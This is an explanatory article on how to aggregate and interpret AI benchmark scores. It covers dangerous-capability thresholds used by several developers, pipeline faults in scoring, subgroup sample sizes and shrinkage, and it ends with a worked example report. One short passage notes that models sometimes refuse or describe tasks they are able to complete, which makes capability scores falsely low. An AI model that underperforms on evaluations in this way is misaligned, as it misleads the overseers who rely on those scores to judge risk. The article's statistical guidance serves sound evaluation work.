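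Meta's results are the clearest real example of a chain. Meta gave four models ten practice machines to break into and divided the work into steps. On average, the models completed between 41% and 54% of the steps, counting each model's best result in ten attempts. None fully compromised a machine. An evaluator could therefore conclude that the models were about halfway to breaking in or that they had no ability at all, depending on whether the evaluator looked only at steps or only at complete break-ins.

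Both views are incomplete because of how Meta ran the test. When a model failed a step, it received the output of a successful attempt and went on to the next step. The step scores therefore show roughly how much of the work a model could take over from a person who can do the rest. The zero shows that these models couldn't complete the whole task alone with a 15-minute limit and two basic tools. A report needs both numbers because a skilled attacker whose assistant does half of the steps poses a different risk from a model that attacks on its own.

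Averages over people can be just as misleading. Reflection AI asked 20 people without a science background to write a plan for a dangerous biological project, ten with help from the model Beam and ten with help from another model, Kimi K3. Nobody did any laboratory work. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but the median was zero in both groups. One Kimi K3 user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material help.

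That conclusion is reasonable for the typical participant, but the risk comes from the exceptional one. If one novice in ten could really get that far, that would matter more than the eight who scored nothing. But with groups this small, the participant may have been unusually able and likely to do well with either model. A plan with one fatal gap could also still earn many points, because separate elements of the plan counted for 80% of the score and progress through the sequence of stages for only 20%.

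### Marks, conditions and comparisons with other models

Anthropic applies different rules to different tests. On two long biology tasks, it treats a score above 0.80 as notable, and Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. On a set of virology questions, the threshold is the experts' average score of 0.221, and the model scored 0.58. Another test has five criteria for each of ten targets. To reach the lower level of concern, a model must meet all five criteria for every target, and Claude Mythos 5.1 met all five for one target.

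Requiring a design to meet every criterion for its target makes sense if a design that fails one is useless. Requiring success on all ten targets guards against a lucky result, but it is harder to justify as a measure of danger. A model that succeeded on nine targets would still fall short of the threshold, even though an attacker may need only one. Anthropic doubts that the test reflects real success and intends to drop it.

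These marks don't settle the decision. Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident that the model crosses the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, but it applies the safeguards as if the model did. For the higher threshold, which concerns replacing world-leading specialists, Anthropic relies heavily on weaknesses its testers observed, including poor strategic judgment and few original ideas. This reasoning treats the work as a chain of steps, many of which the model does well, but Anthropic thinks the missing ones are essential.

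OpenAI's rule is closer to taking the maximum than the average. A model reaches its Critical level for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions, one about finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and the other about planning and executing new kinds of attack, so weakness in one can't offset strength in the other. Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark, but OpenAI also relied on a newer internal test and on experts who watched the model break into a protected browser and operating system. A few such successes are better evidence that an ability exists than any average, but because the first condition specifies "many" systems, evaluators must still judge how widely the ability extends.

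OpenAI has also acted without a positive finding. In August 2026, it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. For its earlier ChatGPT agent, OpenAI applied the safeguards for High capability in biology without definitive evidence that the model met the definition. In both cases, OpenAI treated an uncertain result as a reason for caution, whereas a model that scores just below a numerical threshold passes.

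Meta and Reflection AI instead assess whether a model adds to the risk from models that are already available. Beam scored 61% on a test of practical knowledge about human pathogens, the highest of 13 models. All 13 scored above the reference score of 31%, which is itself higher than the median expert's score. Reflection AI still rates Beam's biological risk as Limited, because comparable models offer similar abilities. Withholding one model does little good if users can download another that is just as capable. But if every developer compares its model with the latest ones, small increases in risk can add up to a large one without any single release counting as a material change.

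### When the marking program decides the score

All these rules depend on the scores being roughly right. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, tested this with 10 models on eight cybersecurity benchmarks, which mostly test knowledge and analysis rather than attacks. They found 15 recurring faults in how the benchmarks prompt models, read their answers and add up the results. A single choice in this process could move a score by more than 80 percentage points.

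On one task, the program left unreadable answers out of the total. Gemma-4 gave two readable answers to 1,000 questions, and both were right, so it scored 100%. Its score was 0.2% when unreadable answers counted as wrong, and 70.9% with a standard way of reading answers. On another benchmark, the answer-length limit was so low that every request to GPT-5.4 failed, and it scored 0.3%. A slightly higher limit raised its score to 81.4%. When Berriche and colleagues standardised the procedure across benchmarks, nine of the 10 models moved at least three places in the ranking on at least one benchmark.

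A falsely low score on a leaderboard understates a model's ability, but in a dangerous-capability evaluation it also makes the model look safer than it is. Even careful reports make small scoring choices that change the result. Beam's 82.1% on the design task is 23 passes in 28 attempts, after Reflection AI excluded two attempts that ran out of time. Counting those two as failures would give 76.7%.

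Refusals can also make scores falsely low, because a model may refuse a task it is able to do. Meta suspects that one of its comparison models solved none of the hard hacking challenges partly because it sometimes described an approach without carrying it out. In ABC-Bench, three models refused every sample of one task. Anthropic tries to avoid the problem by running some tests on a version of the model without safeguards.

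Averages have the advantage of being less sensitive to a fault in one test. If a fault takes 80 points off one of five scores, the mean falls by 16 points. The same fault could lower the maximum in the first example from 90% to 30%, or make a chain that a model can complete look impossible. A developer who uses a maximum or chain rule therefore has to read the responses on whichever test decides the outcome.

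Berriche and colleagues also found that a single component explains 95.25% of the variance in scores across 23 tasks. The choice of rule may still matter, mainly because the component describes how models compare with one another, while danger depends on the level each one reaches. Pooling weak and strong models also raises the figure, and the 10 models tested range from small open ones to GPT-5.4.

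### The defence of a single threshold

Everyone can understand a single number with a threshold and check whether a model is over it. If the developer announces the number and threshold before testing, they also limit selective reporting. Berriche and colleagues describe a benchmark that publishes three measures of the same responses without naming a main one. One model, Primus-Merged, scored 0.3% on one measure and 80.0% on another. A developer who could choose the measure after testing could report that model as above or below a 60% threshold.

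Expert judgment gives a developer who wants to release a model even more room, because the developer can usually find some step at which the model is still weak. Outsiders can't recompute a verdict that a model has poor strategic judgment. An independent review by MCNAIR notes how much Anthropic's decision on the higher threshold depends on human-intensive evaluations. Developers may also be relying less on fixed thresholds. According to *Section 2*, an outside summary of an earlier Anthropic card, the policy the company adopted in February 2026 puts less emphasis on binary thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk.

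The defence supports fixing the rule in advance, but the rule doesn't have to be an average. Before testing, a developer could publish the routes to harm it is worried about, a pass mark for each step, the number of attempts, and how it will count refusals and unreadable answers. It could also promise stronger safeguards if a model passes every step of any one route. Outsiders could check this rule as easily as a mean, and it would handle both five-score examples correctly. The pass marks should depend on how much help a user would plausibly have, because a model's failure at a step offers little protection if a skilled person can easily do that step for the user.

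A rule with more thresholds gives a model more chances to cross one by luck, especially when a step has only a few test items. The experts who list the routes may also miss one, so expert testing still makes sense alongside the fixed rule, as long as it can add safeguards but not remove them.

### Why low DIF does not show that a model is safe

If a DIF analysis of a dangerous-capability test finds no item that works differently for different model families, the test seems sound and a low score on it seems more believable. But the analysis doesn't show whether the models are dangerous, because it compares models that have already been matched on ability. If every model from two developers passes every item 95% of the time, no item shows DIF, and all of the models are dangerous. Meta's and Reflection AI's comparisons with other models have a similar limitation, because a danger that all the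 models share doesn't count against any of them.

Low DIF supports using the same mark for different developers' models. If an essential step were easier for one developer's models than for other models with the same total score, that score would imply greater danger from the first developer's models.

High differential item functioning (DIF) may even be the warning sign. Suppose one developer's models all score 90% in one domain and between 25% and 30% in the other four, while other developers' models with the same average score evenly across all five. The items in the first domain would show large DIF in that developer's favour. An analyst who removed those items as biased would lower the average for that developer's models from 40% to 27.5% and delete the only evidence that they can cause harm.

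## How many items a subgroup needs, and what to report

Subgroup profiles, screens for biased items and separate pass marks for the steps of a chain all divide a test into smaller parts, and a score based on fewer items is less certain. A profile that is mostly noise can be worse than an overall average, because it directs attention to weaknesses that don't exist.

### Telling 80% from 70%

Suppose a model would answer a share p of all chemistry questions of a certain kind correctly. Its score on n of these questions, picked at random, has a standard error of

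√(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.8 and 50 questions, the standard error is 5.7 percentage points, so the 95% interval extends about 11 points either way.

This interval describes how the model would do on similar questions that aren't in the test. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the benchmark's questions but not on the wider population. A claim that a model is weak at chemistry is about the wider population of chemistry questions.

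To compare two subgroups with separate sets of items, an evaluator needs this many items in each:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For true accuracies of 80% and 70%, n is 7.85 × 0.37 / 0.01, or about 290 items per set. For 80% and 75%, it is about 1,090. With only 50 items in each set, the evaluator would detect the 10-point gap about 21% of the time.

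A profile of 20 subgroups therefore needs about 5,800 items to show 10-point gaps reliably. Even MMLU, with 14,042 items, averages only 246 per subject.

The formula also assumes that items are independent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the example of DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for questions that share a passage makes the standard error 3.05 times as large, so DROP is about as informative as 1,030 independent questions. A subgroup of 50 questions about five passages could likewise be less informative than 50 independent questions.

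Adding items to a subgroup doesn't correct bias in how they were chosen. In *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) simulated samples of chatbot responses in which responses that users had rejected were about twice as likely to be included as others. The bias persisted as the samples grew. A subgroup built from user complaints would probably have a similar bias, however many items it contained.

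### The lowest of twenty scores

Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80% in each of 20 subgroups, and each subgroup has 50 items. The lowest of the 20 observed scores will average about 69% and the highest about 90%, so sampling error alone produces a gap of about 21 points.

The lowest score also depends on how finely the evaluator divides the test. Here are the averages for the same 1,000 items and the same even model:

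| Subgroups | Items in each | Average lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 77% |
| 10 | 100 | 74% |
| 20 | 50 | 69% |
| 50 | 20 | 58% |

A developer who reports 50 subgroups will therefore look worse than one who reports five, even if their models are identical. Worst-group scores are comparable only when both developers use the same subgroups and similar numbers of items.

Significance tests have the same problem. If an evaluator tests 20 subgroups at the 5% level and none really differs, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, if the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so the evaluator tests each subgroup at 0.25%. The 1.96 in the formula becomes 3.02, and the number of items needed to tell 80% from 70% rises from 290 to about 550. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict because it limits the expected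 share of false alarms among the flagged subgroups, not the chance of getting any.

Strict corrections for multiple comparisons make real weaknesses easier to miss, so they are a poor choice for a safety test. An evaluator can instead retest the lowest-scoring subgroup on new items, which is also how to check whether a reversal between two models was luck. This requires extra items for only one subgroup instead of all 20, but the evaluator must be able to write or collect them.

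### Matched items and repeated attempts

Evaluators need fewer items when both scores come from the same ones, as when two models answer the same chemistry questions or one model answers the same questions in two languages. The variance of the difference between the scores is then

(Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)) / n

The covariance is positive if items that are hard in one case tend to be hard in the other. For scores of 80% and 70% with a correlation of 0.5 between the item results, the required number of items falls from two sets of 290 to one set of about 147. Miller recommends this paired analysis whenever two models are run on the same test, since it requires nothing extra.

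Matching can't help compare one model's history and chemistry scores, because no item belongs to both subjects. It can help show whether the drop from history to chemistry is larger for one model than for another, and this comparison distinguishes a weak model from a hard subgroup.

Repeated attempts also reduce noise, but only the part that comes from a model answering the same question differently each time. In one of Miller's examples, two models answer 198 questions. Asking each question ten times instead of once reduces the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. Unlimited repeats would still leave it at about 6.6, because the test has only 198 questions.

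### Pulling noisy scores towards the mean

A hierarchical model treats the subgroups as related, so that results in one help to estimate the others. In its simplest form, it gives each subgroup this estimate:

estimate = γ × subgroup score + (1 − γ) × overall mean

γ = σ² / (σ² + d)

Here σ² is the variance of true accuracy across subgroups and d is the squared standard error of the subgroup's score. This pull towards the mean, called shrinkage, is weakest where the standard error is smallest, as it is with regularised item difficulties.

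Shrinkage can hide a real weakness. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80% in 19 subgroups and 50% in one, with 50 items in each. The overall mean is 78.5%, and σ is 6.5 points. In the strong subgroups, shrinkage reduces the typical error from 5.7 points to about 3.3. In the weak one, γ is 0.46 and the estimate averages 65%, which is 15 points too high. With 500 items in the weak subgroup, the estimate would average 53%.

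The best evidence on this trade-off comes from simulated clinical trials. Wolbers, Pedrera Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation*, simulated trials with 25 overlapping subgroups and a drug that didn't work in one of them. These are the results with and without shrinkage:

| | Raw estimates | Shrunk estimates |
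|---|---|---|
| Trials in which the useless subgroup came out worst | 51% | 63–67% |
| 95% intervals for that subgroup that contained the truth | 95% | 73–93% |
| 95% intervals for whichever subgroup came out worst that contained the truth | 81% | 89–93% |

Shrinkage was better at finding the problem subgroup, presumably because it pulls the estimates for small, noisy subgroups furthest toward the average, which keeps them from ranking last by chance. But it also made the drug, which did nothing in the problem subgroup, appear to have between a quarter and three fifths of its average benefit there. Some of the methods used a horseshoe prior, which is meant to leave large differences alone, but their intervals for that subgroup were among the least reliable.

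Different methods do better in the last two rows of the table because the rows concern different subgroups, so a report can print both the raw and the shrunk scores. An evaluator who was worried about Swahili before the test should look at its raw score and interval. If the evaluator noticed Swahili only because it scored lowest, the raw score is probably too low and the shrunk score is a better guess.

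It also matters what value the scores are pulled towards. Kawano and colleagues estimated the accuracy of Microsoft's phi-4 model on 34 types of task from about 27 answers per type, and checked the estimates against the model's full results. Pulling every score towards a common mean barely helped. The typical error fell from 8.2 points to 5.9 when they also used the share of earlier models that had answered each question correctly, and grouped the tasks by benchmark. With this method, the score for a type of task that was hard for earlier models is pulled towards a low value instead of the overall average, so the estimate is less likely to hide a weakness that most models share. The method does little to expose a weakness that only the new model has, because earlier models' results don't reflect it.

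### From worst-group accuracy to hidden subgroups

Researchers faced these problems with image classifiers before language models were widely used. In 2020, Sagawa and colleagues studied classifiers that had learned to recognise waterbirds partly by the water behind them. The classifiers did well on average but badly on waterbirds shown against land. The researchers reported accuracy in the worst group and trained classifiers to improve it directly.

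That approach requires someone to label the groups. Also in 2020, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues described hidden subgroups in medical images. A program for detecting collapsed lungs did much better on X-rays that showed a chest drain, which treats the condition, than on X-rays of untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis. Because the data had no label for chest drains, the failure went unnoticed in the average until someone looked for it. Researchers have since written programs that search a model's errors for such groups.

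In 2021, Koh and colleagues published a collection of tests built from real differences between hospitals, regions and users. They used worst-group accuracy for some of these tests. For product reviews, where there were many reviewers, they used the accuracy at the 10th percentile of reviewers, which is much less affected than the minimum by one reviewer scoring low by chance. The same measure would suit a language benchmark with hundreds of small categories, but it could miss a serious failure in a single category.

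### Choosing the subgroups

The simplest subgroups are the categories that a benchmark's designers supply, such as MMLU's subjects. They are the same for every model and are fixed before anyone sees the results. But Uzunoğlu and colleagues argue that such categories can be missing, incomplete or too coarse, as the chest drains illustrate. They instead compute HARMONY, their measure of evenness, from clusters of items on which a model makes similar predictions. They checked the clustering on an invented benchmark with known subjects, where each question had two paraphrases and two lookalikes that shared its words but had different answers. HARMONY values from the clusters correlated strongly with those from the true subjects.

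Clusters that differ from model to model can't serve as rows in a table that compares models. An evaluator who tries many clusterings will also eventually find a cluster that scores low by luck. *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery*, a 2026 paper on clinical trials, corrects for this kind of luck by adding random noise to the results many times, repeating the search each time, and measuring how much luck typically inflates the winning subgroup's result. The analyst then subtracts that amount, along with a smaller correction for the subgroup originally chosen.

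Evaluators can also define subgroups before the test, using features such as whether a question contains a negation, a number or an image. These features are easy to apply to new items, but they reveal only weaknesses that someone thought to look for. Combining features quickly leaves few items in each subgroup. A test of 1,000 items in five languages, with four types of request and two prompt lengths, has 40 combinations, averaging 25 items each. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026), a study of medical AI, found that the chance of detecting a difference fell sharply as subgroups became more specific, and that simple intervals were too narrow for small subgroups.

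The approaches work best in sequence. An evaluator can look for clusters in one set of items, have a person describe what the items in a weak cluster share, and then write new items with that feature. A low score on the new items can't be a product of the search.

### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google benchmark that began in roughly this way. The team collected widely shared posts about elementary mistakes by AI models, grouped a pilot set of 500 prompts into 23 narrow skills, and then wrote new prompts for each skill. The final test has 544 prompts covering 20 skills, in 136 families of four close variants. In one prompt, the model must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

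The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, the five averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

Repetition alone causes some of this drop. If a model has a 97% chance of getting each answer right and its errors are independent, it will get four in a row right 89% of the time and eight in a row 78% of the time. The drop by itself therefore doesn't show that the model has a weak subgroup. It still matters to someone who plans to leave the model unsupervised, because a single-try score overstates how often the model will get every answer right.

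The types of error are better evidence of unevenness. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than on text. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that 316 of the 544 prompts (58%) include an image, so prompts with images would produce most of the errors even if all prompts were equally hard. But the error rate on prompts with images is still at least about twice the rate on text-only prompts.

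Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries, so the benchmark overstates how often models fail simple questions in general. Some skills also have very few families, such as causal reasoning with two and basic arithmetic with three. A model that passes both causal reasoning families scores 100%, but the 95% interval runs from 16% to 100%. The benchmark has enough items for an overall score and a comparison of images with text, but not for a profile of 20 skills.

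How consistently a model answers the same question can also differ between subgroups. *EarthRecord* (2026), a test of questions about satellite images, ran each question three times. Requiring three correct answers instead of one lowered the six leading models' scores by 6.8 points on mapping questions but only 2.4 on questions they could answer by computing from recorded data. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the agency's guide, describes two reasoning tasks on which a set of models averaged about 83%. On one, the models tended to get the same questions right every time, while on the other their answers to each question varied more. Knowing which kind of task they have would help someone who plans to check a model's work by asking twice.

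### A report for one model

NIST has also drafted guidance on running benchmarks. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes it as voluntary practices in three stages, ending with analysis and reporting. Miller recommends reporting the number of questions and the standard error with every score.

Here is an example report for an invented model, D. The evaluator chose six subgroups before the test. The last column shows each score after pulling it towards 85.2%, the mean of the five large subgroups. This adjustment assumes that true accuracy varies between subgroups with a standard deviation of 8 points.

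| Subgroup | Items | Score | 95% interval | Shrunk estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 300 | 92.0% | 88.4–94.6% | 91.7% |
| Arithmetic | 300 | 89.0% | 85.0–92.1% | 88.8% |
| Biology | 300 | 88.0% | 83.8–91.2% | 87.9% |
| Law | 300 | 86.0% | 81.6–89.5% | 86.0% |
| Chemistry | 300 | 71.0% | 65.6–75.8% | 72.4% |
| Diagrams | 20 | 65.0% | 43.3–81.9% | 77.9% |
| All items | 1,520 | 84.9% | 83.0–86.6% | |

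The model's aggregate score is 84.9% when every item counts equally and 81.8% when every subgroup does. Weighting subgroups equally keeps the large ones from dominating the score, but a small subgroup can then contribute most of the uncertainty. The equal-subgroup score is much less certain, at plus or minus 3.8 points, and the 20 diagram items account for 85% of its variance. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) gives a similar example with tasks of 200, 10,000 and 20,000 questions, in which noise in the smallest task hid a real difference between two models.

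Chemistry has the lowest shrunk estimate and is a better-supported weakness than diagrams, which have the lowest raw score. The chemistry score is about 18 points below the average of the other four large subgroups. This gap is more than six standard errors and remains clearly significant after correction for six comparisons. Because the evaluator singled out chemistry only after seeing the results, they tested the model on 300 new chemistry items. It scored 73.0%, with an interval of 67.7% to 77.7%, and this is the figure to quote. On the original items, twenty other models scored only 4 points lower in chemistry than in the other large subgroups, so question difficulty explains little of the gap.

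**Item screening.** Before scoring, experts reviewed 60 items with suspicious results across other models. They removed eight with wrong answer keys and corrected the marking of five. A later analysis flagged 41 of the remaining items for DIF between model families, but nobody could say what was wrong with them, so they stayed in the test. Without them, the overall score would be 85.5% and the chemistry score 73.2%. The weakness in chemistry therefore doesn't depend on those items.

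Which row matters depends on whether the user's work calls for the mean, the maximum or a chain of abilities. A school that wants help with history lessons can largely ignore the chemistry score. A laboratory that needs every step of a chemical calculation to be right should not rely on the 84.9%, and should also ask what share of questions the model gets right on every attempt.

The report should say that the diagram score is inconclusive. A model with a true accuracy of 85% would get 13 or fewer of 20 items right about 2% of the time, which is above the 0.8% cut-off for testing six subgroups. About 70 diagram items would give an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 20 points at that cut-off, so the evaluator needs to write about 50 more.
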